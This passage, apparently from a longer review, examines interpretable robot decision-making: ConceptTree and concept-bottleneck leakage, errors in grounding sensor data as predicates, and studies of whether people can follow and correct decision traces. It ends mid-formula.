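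*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, a system that also automates the choice of concepts. A vision-language model looks at sample images and lists the quantities that matter. For a skiing game, these include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed, which requires more than one frame. Another model then writes code to extract these quantities from images that a separate program has divided into regions. Because this code is too slow for reinforcement learning, a small neural network learns to reproduce its results about 20,000 times faster. The network's outputs go to a tree much like an ICCT.

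On the skiing game, a grid world and a simulated motorway, iTRACE performed nearly as well as a neural policy that worked directly from images. The small network matched the code on most quantities, but that comparison can't reveal errors in the code itself. The researchers didn't test iTRACE on a physical robot or measure directly whether people could interpret its decisions.

### ConceptTree on four tasks

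Wen and colleagues tested ConceptTree on a physical arm, which had to heat bread, put away fruit and snacks, prepare iced cola, and brew coffee by hand. For each task, they recorded five training episodes and trained the system five times, using a different random seed each time.

The loss for the layer that computes the concept values is

L_concept + w · L_skill

L_concept measures disagreement with GPT-5.1's labels. L_skill measures how badly a temporary linear classifier predicts the correct skill from the concept values, and w is the weight on L_skill. (Wen and colleagues call this weight λ, but Koh's λ multiplies the concept loss instead.) Once this layer is trained, the classifier is discarded and an ordinary decision tree is trained to choose skills from the concept values. The concepts are therefore trained partly to predict skills, as in joint training, but the tree is trained afterwards,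 as in sequential training.

The version with history also uses the previous step's concept values. At the first step, the robot fills their place with the current ones.

Each episode's score is its completion rate, the share of steps completed before the first wrong skill choice. If the bread robot chooses correctly four times and then makes a mistake, it scores 4/7, or 57%, even if its last two choices are right. This measure suits long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, but it doesn't show whether the robot could recover.

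The table gives average completion rates in percent. The black-box policy is a vision-language model that chose skills from images and a task description. The linear classifier used the same concept values as ConceptTree.

| Task | Steps | Black-box policy, no history | ConceptTree, no history | Black-box policy, with history | Linear classifier, with history | ConceptTree, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
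| Fruits-Snacks | 9 | 42.5 | 95.6 | 43.1 | 100.0 | 94.9 |
| Heat-Bread | 7 | 40.0 | 35.7 | 68.0 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Cola | 9 | 21.3 | 78.4 | 19.6 | 87.3 | 95.1 |
| Coffee | 11 | 5.1 | 22.5 | 5.5 | 18.2 | 37.1 |

With history, ConceptTree did better than the black-box policy on every task, most clearly on Cola (95.1% to 19.6%). Without history, the black-box policy did better on Heat-Bread (40.0% to 35.7%), though ConceptTree's results there had a standard deviation of 7 points.

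Without history, the bread task has two ambiguities. The door is shut both before and after heating (steps 4 and 5). It is open with the bread inside at step 3, when the robot should close the door, and at step 6, when it should take the bread out. A tree that knows only these facts can complete at most four steps, for a score of 57%, and scores 29% if it chooses to take the bread out at step 3. The previous values resolve both ambiguities, because the door was open before step 4 and shut before step 5.

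The result on Coffee is less encouraging. ConceptTree scored 37.1%, or about four correct steps out of 11, and the standard deviation across seeds was 17.4 points, so one training run could easily score 20% and the next 55%. The evaluation also used only five episodes for Coffee, compared with 10 for each of the other tasks.

The black-box policy may not be a strong baseline, because it seems to have worked from the task description without training on the recorded episodes, whereas ConceptTree learned from recordings of the same task. Wen and colleagues didn't include an ordinary neural network trained to choose skills from those recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how much the concept layer raises or lowers performance. The linear classifier is a fairer comparison for the tree itself, and the tree outperformed it on three tasks, by about 5 points on Heat-Bread, 8 on Cola and 19 on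 Coffee.

### The microwave error

Wen and colleagues use the tree's structure to find which concept to correct after the tree chooses the wrong skill. Their method compares the path the tree took with every path that leads to the right skill, and picks the one that stays the same for longest before diverging. It then selects the concept tested at the point where the two paths split.

The tree chose "open" instead of "close" for the microwave. The paths to these two actions split at the test for "bread inside microwave", which had a threshold of 0.578. The researchers corrected the concept's value from 0.555 to 1.0, but any value above the threshold would have had the same effect at that test. This makes a tree easier to correct than a weighted sum, where the exact value also matters.

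The low value triggered the error but only partly explains it. The concept layer learned from labels of 0 and 1, so a value of 0.555 means "more likely true than false". If the system had rounded its values before passing them to the tree, this one would have counted as true.

The choice of "open" was also strange because the correct skill, "close", only applies when the door is already open. Either the path to "open" didn't test whether the door was open, or the test returned the wrong result. An engineer could prevent this class of errors with a rule that blocks "open" when the door's value is high.

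The other examples work the same way. In the fruit and snacks task, the robot chose to open a cabinet that was already open because the value for the open door was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.29. The method requires someone to know the right skill. It finds a concept whose value, if changed, would redirect the decision, but that value may not be wrong, so a person still has to compare it with the image.

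### How leakage spoils a trace

Correcting a concept's value only makes sense if the value represents that concept and nothing else. Leakage breaks this condition because the value then also encodes other information.

If the switch looks slightly different after the robot has set it, the concept layer could learn to give "bread on plate" a value of 0.05 before heating and 0.15 after, though the plate is empty both times. Both values are close to 0, so the loss for the concept barely increases. When the door is shut, the tree could then choose "open" if "bread on plate" is above 0.1 and "set the switch" otherwise.

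The trace would record the calculation exactly, but a reader would think the decision depended on the plate. If someone moved the camera so that the switch was out of view, the robot would start making mistakes that seemed unrelated to the plate. An intervention could also cause trouble. If an operator saw the empty plate and corrected the value from 0.15 to 0, the tree would behave as if the bread were still cold.

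High concept accuracy doesn't rule this out. Rounded to true or false, 0.05 and 0.15 are both correct.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) found that neither joint nor sequential training met all the goals for these models, and suggested that independent training may be the only way to meet them. The parts of the images that the concepts responded to didn't seem to correspond to anything meaningful.

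Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) go further, arguing in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept, but the usual loss doesn't prevent it from containing more. The design limits how many values reach f, but a single value could in principle encode the whole image and still meet the training requirement.

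Leakage was measured by training two small networks to guess facts missing from the concept list. One received only the correct concepts, while the other also received the model's internal values. If the extra values improve the guesses, they contain information beyond the concepts.

On MPI3D, an image benchmark, models had to identify an object's shape, and the concept list left out its horizontal position. A concept bottleneck model's values still removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about that position, not much less than the 35.0% for an ordinary network. They also removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. Leakage was only 1.4% on a set of animal pictures, so it depends heavily on the data and the list of concepts.

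### Enforcing the bottleneck

The remedy from Almudévar and colleagues, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a third term to the loss that penalises any difference between a concept's internal value and the value expected from the correct label alone. For a true-or-false concept, the target is 3 when it is true and −3 when it is false. If "bread on plate" is false, this term pushes its value towards −3 whatever the switch looks like. Training also adds random noise to the values, which makes small differences hard to use.

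A weight called γ controls the strength of this penalty. On MPI3D, stronger penalties removed the leakage but also most of the accuracy:

| Model | Uncertainty removed about horizontal position | Correct shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Minimal model, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Minimal model, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Minimal model, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% |

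The ordinary concept model identified almost every shape, even though its named concepts contained very little information about shape. Nearly all of its success must have come from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy shouldn't count against their method, since it shows that the predictions rely less on unnamed information. Lower accuracy is still a disadvantage for a robot that has to finish the job, but it clearly shows engineers that the list of concepts is inadequate.

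Accuracy fell less where the concepts described the task well. On the bird pictures, a low γ slightly reduced leakage without lowering accuracy, and a high γ reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even a high γ reduced the measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Interventions generally became more reliable, whereas correcting many concepts in an ordinary concept model sometimes increased its errors.

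Rounding every value to true or false is a simpler option. It removes the difference between 0.05 and 0.15 before the decision, but the network could still encode extra information through systematic errors in some concepts. Rounding also removes the network's uncertainty from the tree's input.

Another fault arises when several true-or-false concepts describe one fact. The bread robot has separate values for the bread being on the counter, in the microwave and on the plate, and nothing stops two of them from being high at once. Almudévar and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment, where a concept model often gave near-certain values to several mutually exclusive classes. Their method can treat the bread's location as a single concept with several possible answers.

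### Might ConceptTree leak?

ConceptTree has no true bottleneck by the standard of Almudévar and colleagues. It keeps graded values between 0 and 1, nothing in its loss penalises extra information, and L_skill rewards any information that helps predict the skill, even if it is unrelated to the concept's name. Wen and colleagues report no leakage test and don't say how often the concept values are correct, so leakage can only be inferred.

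The experiments with the weight w give some reason to suspect that the concept values carry extra information. On Coffee, raising w from 0 to 1 increased the completion rate from 44.0% to 80.4%. These figures use the best tree depth for each weight, so they are higher than the main result. Coffee also seems to have the largest gaps in its list of concepts. For example, the robot has to refill a gooseneck kettle before pouring from it, but no concept records whether that kettle is full. The skill loss may have helped by causing the values of other concepts to encode such facts.

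A more innocent possible explanation is that the skill loss made the named values more accurate by directing the network to the differences that matter. Coffee has only 55 individually labelled images, and GPT-5.1 may have mislabelled some subtle details. Wen and colleagues consider the loss helpful where the stages of a task look alike, but write that it can "over-distort the concept space" in easier tasks. On Cola, the completion rate fell from 95.3% at a small weight to about 75% at the largest weights.

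The bread task provides some evidence against severe leakage. If the values had also encoded whether the bread was heated, the tree wouldn't have needed history to get past the fourth step. Without history, it scored 35.7%, well below the 57% possible from the named facts alone.

A tree also restricts leakage more than a weighted sum does, because each test extracts only one yes-or-no answer from a value. To extract more, the tree has to test the same value again with a different threshold. If a path tests whether "bread on plate" is above 0.1 and then whether it is above 0.6, the tree has sorted a true-or-false fact into three groups, and an engineer can see this in the printout. The repeated tests may only reflect the network's uncertainty, so they are a reason to investigate.

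One direct test for leakage would be to round all the values, retrain the tree and measure how far performance falls. Another would be to check whether the values predict the position of the switch better than the correct concept labels do. Setting w to zero removes the reward for leakage and seems to reduce performance only modestly on three of the tasks, with completion rates of 78.0% on Heat-Bread, 90.0% on Cola and 95.6% on Fruits-Snacks. Even then, the values may not be clean, because the tree still learns from graded predictions and can use whatever they contain.

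### When the deciding fact has no name

The bread robot's list omits "bread heated" and "switch set" because Wen and colleagues allow only concepts of certain types that are visible in a single image. Heated bread, for example, may look the same as cold bread.

With history, the tree can use the door as a substitute for the switch's state. If the door was shut at the last decision and is still shut, the robot has presumably set the switch in between. This works as long as the skill succeeds. Wen and colleagues say their vision-based skills can reach success rates above 90%, so an occasional failure is likely. If the gripper slips off the switch, the door and the bread look exactly as they would after a successful attempt. The tree would then choose "open", and the robot would serve cold bread. Every concept value in the trace would still be correct, because no concept records whether the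 switch is set.

An engineer could add a concept for the missing fact and supply it from a source other than the camera. Recording that the robot ran the "set switch" skill would be easy, but the record would be wrong after a slip. A sensor that measures whether the microwave is drawing power would be more reliable. For Kamale and Berenson's oil-changing robot, the equivalent was a predicate that recorded whether the cap had been opened. In both cases, someone has to notice that a fact is missing, which is less likely when the system performs well through leakage.

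Koh and colleagues discuss adding a direct connection from the image to the decision, so that f can use facts that aren't on the list. This could restore accuracy, but it weakens interventions. If an operator corrects "bread inside microwave", the direct connection may still encode the microwave as empty, and the decision may not change.

Almudévar and colleagues suggest, for future work, adding an unnamed value to hold useful information that the concepts leave out, while the penalty keeps such information out of the named values. If a tree used the unnamed value, its trace would contain a test such as "unnamed value above 0.4". An engineer couldn't say what the test meant, but could count how many decisions depended on it.

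## How sensor data become symbols, and what happens when they are wrong

A printout makes it obvious when a controller tests an unnamed value, but not when a named value is wrong. The trace contains "bread inside microwave: false" whether the microwave is empty or the camera missed the bread, because grounding, the step that turns sensor data into predicates, finishes before the trace begins.

### The symbol grounding problem

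In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unknown words. He argued that a program that only manipulates symbols has the same problem, because it combines symbols by their shapes, and the symbols get their meaning only from the people who read them.

Predicate names in a planning domain matter only to human readers. If an engineer replaced "clear" with "p7" and "smaller" with "p8" throughout the Hanoi domain, the planner would find the same seven moves and VAL would accept them.

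Harnad was writing about minds and wanted to know how symbols could have meaning for the system itself. Robot engineers only need "clear" to be true exactly when nothing is on the block, but his proposed solution is still relevant to them. It connects the basic symbols to the senses through learned detectors, which pick out the features that distinguish a category from others it could be confused with. He considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning these features. He also warned that people badly underestimate the difficulty of connecting symbols to the world when they treat perception as a peripheral device to be attached to a finished symbol system.

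Many robots now have such detectors, but their engineers often attach them to a symbol system that is already finished. In *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues survey systems in which people choose the predicates in advance and a neural network learns to recognise them. They consider this approach effective for constrained tasks but limited to well-structured surroundings. A correct plan can also fail because its symbols are too coarse. If the microwave door is ajar, "microwave door open" must be true or false, and neither value shows whether the gripper fits through the gap.

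All the interpretable designs depend on detectors in this way, whether the predicates go into a planner's initial state, a rule's condition or a tree's test. Repairing the logic can increase this dependence. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a robot that has to put a peg in a hole blocked by a black cube. A vision-language model finds that the behaviour tree never checks whether the hole is free and adds that condition, so the robot removes the cube first. The new tree is better, but it also relies on perception to determine correctly whether the hole is free.

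A decision trace thus shows which predicate the decision relied on and its value, but not why the detector reported that value. Some detectors can print reasons. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot that had to open two windows. A vision-language model reported that one of them was closed when it was already open, and its printed explanation was that the panes were aligned with the frame and no gap was visible. Like a VLA's printed reasoning, this explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

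### The arithmetic of misreadings

Suppose a decision tests four predicates, and the detector reads each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all four are right is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

and the chance that they are all right in ten such decisions is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

For a 90% chance of getting through the ten decisions without a misreading, each reading would have to be correct about 99.7% of the time. Merler and colleagues' household tasks require up to 120 readings. At 95% accuracy per reading, the chance of getting all 120 right would be 0.2%, and at 99% it would be only 30%.

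Real figures differ from these because errors are rarely independent. If glare on the microwave door hides the bread, it will probably hide it at the next step too. If all ten decisions use the same four predicates and the detector repeats every mistake, the chance of an error-free run is 81% instead of 13%. But in the other 19% of runs, looking again doesn't correct the error.

Many errors also leave the decision unchanged. A decision tree tests only the predicates on its path, so a wrong value for "bread on plate" does not affect the decision if the path never tests it. Albinhassan and colleagues note that a planner's estimated state has to be correct only for the facts the plan depends on.

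Other errors can cause more than a single wrong step. Merler and colleagues found that if the detector wrongly reports a precondition as false, the planner may rule out an action it needs and reach a dead end. If it wrongly reports one as true, the robot may repeatedly attempt an impossible action. Their simulator rejects such actions, but a physical arm might keep pushing against the window.

### When misreadings outweigh good planning

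*ViPlan* compares two ways of using a vision-language model. In one, the model answers yes-or-no questions about predicates and a classical planner chooses the actions. In the other, the model chooses the actions itself. Merler and colleagues tested five open models on 75 tasks with coloured blocks and 75 in a simulated household. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

| Method | Blocks | Household |
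|---|---|---|
| Model reads predicates, planner chooses actions | 46% | 5% |
| Model chooses actions directly | 9% | 34% |

The planner's performance collapsed in the household, where the models' readings were also less accurate. With blocks, the stronger models were almost always right about predicates such as "on" and "left of". In the household, even the strongest stayed below 90% on "open", "next to" and "reachable". GPT-5.2, which the researchers ran for comparison, also did better with the planner on blocks but worse with it in the household.

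When the researchers gave one model blank images under the direct method, its average success in the household stayed at 24%, while on blocks it fell from 16% to 4%. In the household, the model apparently relied on general knowledge about households and on the written information in its prompt. The direct method's lead there therefore doesn't mean that it saw the scene better. It was less vulnerable to misreadings partly because it used the picture so little.

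### Checking before and after each action

One remedy for wrong predicates is to check them repeatedly as the robot works. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) presents VAP-TAMP, which checks an action's preconditions before the robot acts and its effects afterwards. For each predicate, a vision-language model answers five versions of the same question, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?", and the system uses the majority answer. If the answers disagree, or the model rates the view as insufficient, the model suggests a direction and the robot moves to get a better view. When a check fails, the system corrects its record of the scene and plans again.

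If the five answers had independent errors, the vote would raise the accuracy of each reading from 95% to 99.9%, and the chance of ten error-free decisions from 13% to about 95%. But the same model answers all five questions from the same picture, so if a cup is hidden behind a box, it can give the same wrong answer five times. Moving the camera should help more, because it supplies new evidence.

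On a physical robot, VAP-TAMP completed 88 of 100 household trials, such as cutting a lemon or fetching a plate from a cluttered table. OK-Robot, an earlier system without active perception, completed 76%. Something unexpected, such as a slipped grasp or an object that someone had moved, happened in 72 of the 100 trials. Most of VAP-TAMP's remaining failures were in manipulation.

In simulation, the system completed 66.5% of tasks with both checks, 53.0% with only the check on effects and 41.5% with only the check on preconditions. Checking effects helped more partly because Oloo and colleagues made half of all grasps and cuts fail in the test, and these failures become visible only after the action.

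A failed check doesn't show whether the action failed, the detector misread the result, or the operator lists the wrong effect. VAP-TAMP assumes the domain is right and corrects the state, whereas PDDL-ART uses similar checks to correct the domain.

### Exploring before planning

Albinhassan and colleagues focus on getting the initial state right. In the first phase, a vision-language model receives the robot's view of a simulated home and a list of the objects the goal involves. At each step, it chooses from a few options, such as going to a place, opening a container or looking more closely.

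A conventional program compiles this list and determines what counts as evidence. The model may propose that the apple is in the fridge, but the program records this only if observations from several viewpoints support it or a physical test succeeds, such as picking the apple up and putting it back. General knowledge about kitchens can therefore lead the robot to search the fridge, but it isn't enough for the program to record that the apple is there.

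The second phase receives the recorded facts but no images. A language model suggests actions, a PDDL domain blocks any that aren't applicable, and a search program compares the possible sequences. The table shows success rates on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, two household simulators.

| System | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Two phases, 4 billion parameters | 94.5% | 90.3% |
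| Two phases, 9 billion | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Two phases, 27 billion | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct choice of actions, 27 billion | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct choice of actions, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |

These results are far better than the 5% in *ViPlan*'s household tasks. The models and tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the way the systems collect facts probably matters too. *ViPlan*'s planner starts from readings of every predicate visible in the current view. The two-phase agent needs fewer readings because it collects only the facts its goal requires, and it has better evidence for each because it can look from several places.

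The agent doesn't observe its surroundings again once it has a plan. The method assumes that every action has its expected effect, so the robot would continue with the plan even after a grasp slipped.

### Reasoning with uncertain facts

VAP-TAMP and the two-phase agent both reduce symbols to true or false before they plan. This discards information. For example, the bread robot's tree treated 0.555 as false. CoCo, the controller in *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025), keeps the probabilities and reasons with them. It steered a small drone through a test area with coloured blocks. The drone had to avoid flying over red blocks, keep its distance from yellow ones and stay below 0.8 m/s over green ones.

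CoCo's facts include lines such as

```
0.2 :: over(x, red).
0.1 :: over(x, green).
```

The first means that position x has a 20% chance of being over a red block. The controller then calculates the probability that the drone follows all the rules:

P(C | x, z) = Σⱼ Πₐ P(a = j(a) | x, z, C)

Here C is the set of rules and facts, x the drone's state and z its sensor readings. For each combination j of facts that satisfies the rules, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the individual facts a, then adds the results. In the example program, the drone's speed and its distance from the yellow blocks are well within the limits, so the answer is roughly 0.8. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the red block, which anyone can see by reading the program.

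CoCo also has a measure of "self-doubt", a neural network's estimate of how far the drone tends to stray from its intended position at a given speed, heading and controller setting. If δ(x | θ) is the probability of the drone actually being at x under conditions θ, the adjusted value is

P_θ(C | x, z) = ∫ P(C | x, z) δ(x | θ) dx

CoCo averages the probability of following the rules over all the places where the drone might be. It then searches for a path that balances this probability against travel time.

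Kohaut and colleagues flew the drone 15 times at each of three speeds. A baseline with the same rules and map but without CoCo's self-doubt model crashed in 11 of the 45 flights, always at the highest speed. CoCo chose safer routes at high speed and never crashed.

The self-doubt measures errors in the drone's control, not its perception. An image-segmentation network located the blocks, and the researchers set the uncertainty of those locations in advance. If the network had missed a yellow block, nothing would have indicated that the drone's map was wrong. A detector's probabilities are also useful only if they are accurate, meaning that about 95% of the facts given a probability of 0.95 are true. Oloo and colleagues point out that vision-language models don't provide such a signal, so VAP-TAMP looks for disagreement between answers instead.

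### Finding the stage that failed

Albinhassan and colleagues traced each of their agent's failures to the earliest stage that prevented success. Averaged over the three model sizes, the agent failed 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks while acquiring the initial state and none afterwards. In ALFWorld, it failed 4.5% while acquiring the state and 1.0% afterwards. In some cases, the model overlooked a small object, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop. Better image recognition would help with these failures, but not with others in which the robot ran out of steps before it found the object.

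Perception causes most of these failures only because the planner makes so few mistakes. When the 27-billion-parameter model had to plan by reasoning in text, without the domain or the search, its success in ALFWorld fell from 95.5% to 16.9%. It received the same recorded facts, so the difference must come from planning.

It is harder to tell why a robot failed when a model chooses actions directly from images. The 27-billion-parameter direct model ran out of steps in 44.8% of ALFWorld tasks, but Albinhassan and colleagues caution that running out of steps describes how an attempt ended rather than why it failed. A robot that keeps opening and closing the same cupboard may have misread the scene or lost track of its task.

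*Verify2Act* (2026) classes a failure as an execution failure if the plan was correct but a skill failed, and as a planning failure if the plan could not have achieved the goal. The methods it was compared with carried out an incorrect plan in 5% to 7% of episodes, and *Verify2Act* in none. Under this definition, a logical plan for a misread scene would count as a planning failure, so these figures don't separate perception errors from errors in the planning itself.

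*Verify2Act* also shows that a learned check needs to be tested. It uses a neural model to predict the result of each plan before the robot moves. With a different prediction model, plans that passed the check succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 67% for plans run without the check.

### What a named fault is worth

A sceptic could argue that the trace has little value when perception is opaque. In Albinhassan and colleagues' system, nearly all the failures occur before the readable part begins, and the trace doesn't show which predicate is wrong. Even when engineers find the wrong predicate, they don't know what in the image caused the error or when it will happen again.

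But they can work on a fault once it has been named. If they know that "bread inside microwave" was wrong, they can collect pictures of bread behind the glass, measure how often the detector fails on them and retrain it. They could also replace the detector with a weight sensor without changing the tree. Merler and colleagues' accuracy figures for individual predicates show where such work is most needed.

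This second argument seems stronger when the goal is to find and fix faults, provided that the values mean what their names suggest and someone can establish what was true. It's less persuasive when misreadings are very common, because a planner that completes 5% of its household tasks isn't much use, even if its traces show exactly where the errors occurred.

The sceptic's argument is also stronger where a single misreading can injure someone. If a robot hits a person because the predicate "cell empty?" was wrongly true, the trace will identify the faulty predicate only after the collision. Engineers need to know the detector's error rate before the robot runs, or take the predicate from a safety-rated sensor instead.

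## Whether people can follow a decision trace

Before an engineer can retrain a faulty detector or replace it with a weight sensor, someone has to read a trace and draw the right conclusion. People read traces for different purposes. An operator beside the robot may want to predict its next action, an engineer with a log wants to find the cause of a fault, and whoever holds the stop button has to decide, often within seconds, whether to overrule the robot.

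### Why one skill doesn't guarantee another

Someone who had the bread robot's tree and its 11 values at the moment of the microwave error could follow the branches and correctly predict that the arm would try to open the microwave. They wouldn't learn the cause this way, because 0.555 looks like any other value until somebody compares it with the picture. They also wouldn't know the action was wrong unless they knew the bread was already inside.

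An engineer who finds the cause of an error in the log the next morning is too late to stop the arm. A bystander who sees the gripper reach for a door that is already open can press the stop button without reading the trace. Overruling a robot well also means leaving its correct actions alone. Someone who stops it every time will catch every error but will also keep it from finishing its task.

### Working out a tree's output by hand

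Prediction is the easiest of these skills to test because each answer is either right or wrong. Paleja and colleagues tested it in an online survey of 34 people, using simulated driving controllers. Each participant worked with an ICCT (the team's decision tree with small formulas in its leaves), the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph of rules, and a neural network. They had to calculate the acceleration and lane change that the controller would choose from a list of sensor readings. They did this three times per controller, giving six answers for each one.

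Participants got more answers right with the tree than with the network. They also took less time with both versions of the tree, the drawing and the paragraph, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire. All these differences from the network were statistically significant, and results were similar for the two versions of the tree.

The researchers measured users' accuracy and time directly, and collected opinions only in the questionnaire. According to the paper's abstract, however, users "rated" the trees easier to simulate and quicker to validate. The measurements are better evidence than ratings, since someone can misread a tidy diagram and still rate it highly.

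Participants didn't improve with practice. They were most accurate and answered fastest in the first round, perhaps because they tired later or because the first questions involved fewer cars. A picture of the traffic didn't help significantly either.

The network in the survey was presumably small, since the largest one that Paleja and colleagues trained for one of the survey's two roads had 71,426 parameters, too many for anyone to work through by hand. A VLA is far larger, so the tree's advantage over it in this kind of test would be very large.

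The survey gave participants the readings, but an operator who wants to know what a moving robot will do in three seconds has to guess the future readings first, because the tree can't predict them. Paleja and colleagues also built a live display that highlights the tree's active branches while it drives one of 14 small robot cars, but the survey didn't test whether people could follow the display.

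### A safety driver's wrong belief

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) studied a real car with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) displays concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" during the drive.

CW-Net adds a concept bottleneck to a car's already-trained motion planner. It replaces the planner's final layer, which scores the options, and leaves the rest unchanged, so the car's decisions depend on the concepts. In one of the three test-track events, the one involving parked cars, the researchers used a variant that ran alongside the planner and didn't affect the driving, so the display in that event was a post-hoc explanation.

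In another event, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner had reacted to the cyclist, but the display showed that it hadn't. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car.

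The driver had therefore been making correct predictions from a wrong belief. Those predictions would have stayed correct until the emergency braking failed. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes that later analysis justified this caution. He is one of the study's senior authors and works at Motional, which developed the car.

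A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in September 2026, included online tests based on real traffic situations in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner. The article adds that drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, which is a drawback when they also have to watch the road.

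The displayed concepts can also be wrong. The Rundown AI points to concept classification errors in the study's supplementary results, so a label such as "close to cyclist" doesn't prove that a cyclist is nearby.

Yet Tomov says that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of top driving algorithms. If the car drives well even when some values don't match their names, those values may contain other information, as in the concept models that leaked. This is only a suspicion, because some concept errors may not affect the driving. Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful", which can be true of the values that determine the driving even if their names are misleading.

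### Finding the cause of a fault

Kenny and colleagues' car also kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

Removing the cone was enough to disprove the driver's theory. The engineers then found a better explanation in the display, so they didn't have to guess what to remove next. The display didn't show where the imaginary vehicle came from, but Tomov attributes it to the planner's training data.

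This is encouraging but weak evidence that traces help people debug robots, because no comparison group tried to solve the same problem without the display. The successes with decision trees are also limited as evidence, because the people who read the traces had built the systems. Marton and colleagues knew what their agent was supposed to do when they noticed that its tree had no test for the goal. Wen and colleagues already knew the right skill when they traced the microwave error. At the car manufacturer that Ghzouli and colleagues studied, a safety expert who hadn't helped write the software found its explicit logic hard to follow.

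A fair test would use engineers who had not built the robot. They would investigate the same failures with and without traces, and researchers would record how often the engineers found the true cause and how long it took. Some faults should lie outside the readable part, such as a detector error or a gripper that slips. A trace might make these harder to find if it leads engineers to spend time checking branches that were correct.

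### When people correct the concepts

A concept bottleneck model also lets the reader correct a concept and see the new decision. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps, in two studies that did not involve robots. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people identified photographed birds as one of two sparrow species.

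Each participant classified ten items. The model was right about eight of them, so anyone who always followed it would score 80%. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer, its answer with the six concepts behind it, or the same display with concepts that participants could change. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Help from the model | Emails | Birds | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
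|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the two columns to their left.

In both studies, people who saw the concepts did better than people with no help, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the answer. Being able to edit the concepts barely changed the averages.

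One reason is that more than a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). With birds, participants changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones (33% versus 5%), but they left two thirds of the wrong ones unchanged, even though Bogani and colleagues had chosen photographs in which all six features were clearly visible. A robot's camera often has a worse view, for example when bread is behind the glass of a microwave door.

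Participants classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. Excluding people who never edited a concept raised the average for editable concepts to 86%, just significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. The people who made edits may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding inactive participants made no such difference with emails, so diligence is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. That argument is reasonable, but the email concepts were also vaguer, and careful people may have had less to gain from checking them.

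Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when users find the task difficult, can easily check the concepts and interact with them. The bread robot's concepts are mostly easy to check, but its task is not difficult for a person. Someone watching the robot would know that it should close the microwave, and choosing that skill directly would be quicker than finding and correcting "bread inside microwave". The corrected concept would mainly be useful afterwards, to the engineer retraining the detector.

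Robots also choose a sequence of actions, whereas each email or bird required a separate decision. Bogani and colleagues describe an experiment by Das and colleagues (2023) that is closer in this respect. Concept-based explanations helped people improve at two games, based on how well they played without help before and after the explanations. Each group had only 15 people, and they couldn't edit the concepts.

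### Trusting the robot too much

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong decision. In the bird study, people with no help correctly identified about 69% of the birds that the model got wrong. Those who saw the model's answer identified about 55%, and those who also saw its concepts identified about 50%. Many participants seem to have accepted the model's wrong answers, and seeing the concepts didn't prevent this. However, these differences were not statistically significant, and each person saw only two such birds.

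In the email study, showing concepts had the opposite effect. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. The difference was barely statistically significant. The concepts may have given people a reason to doubt the answer. The two studies don't settle whether traces increase or reduce over-trust.

Over-trust also has to be weighed against needless overruling. If the model is right with probability r, and users correct a share h of its wrong answers but spoil a share s of its right ones, their effect on accuracy is

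(1 − r)h − rs

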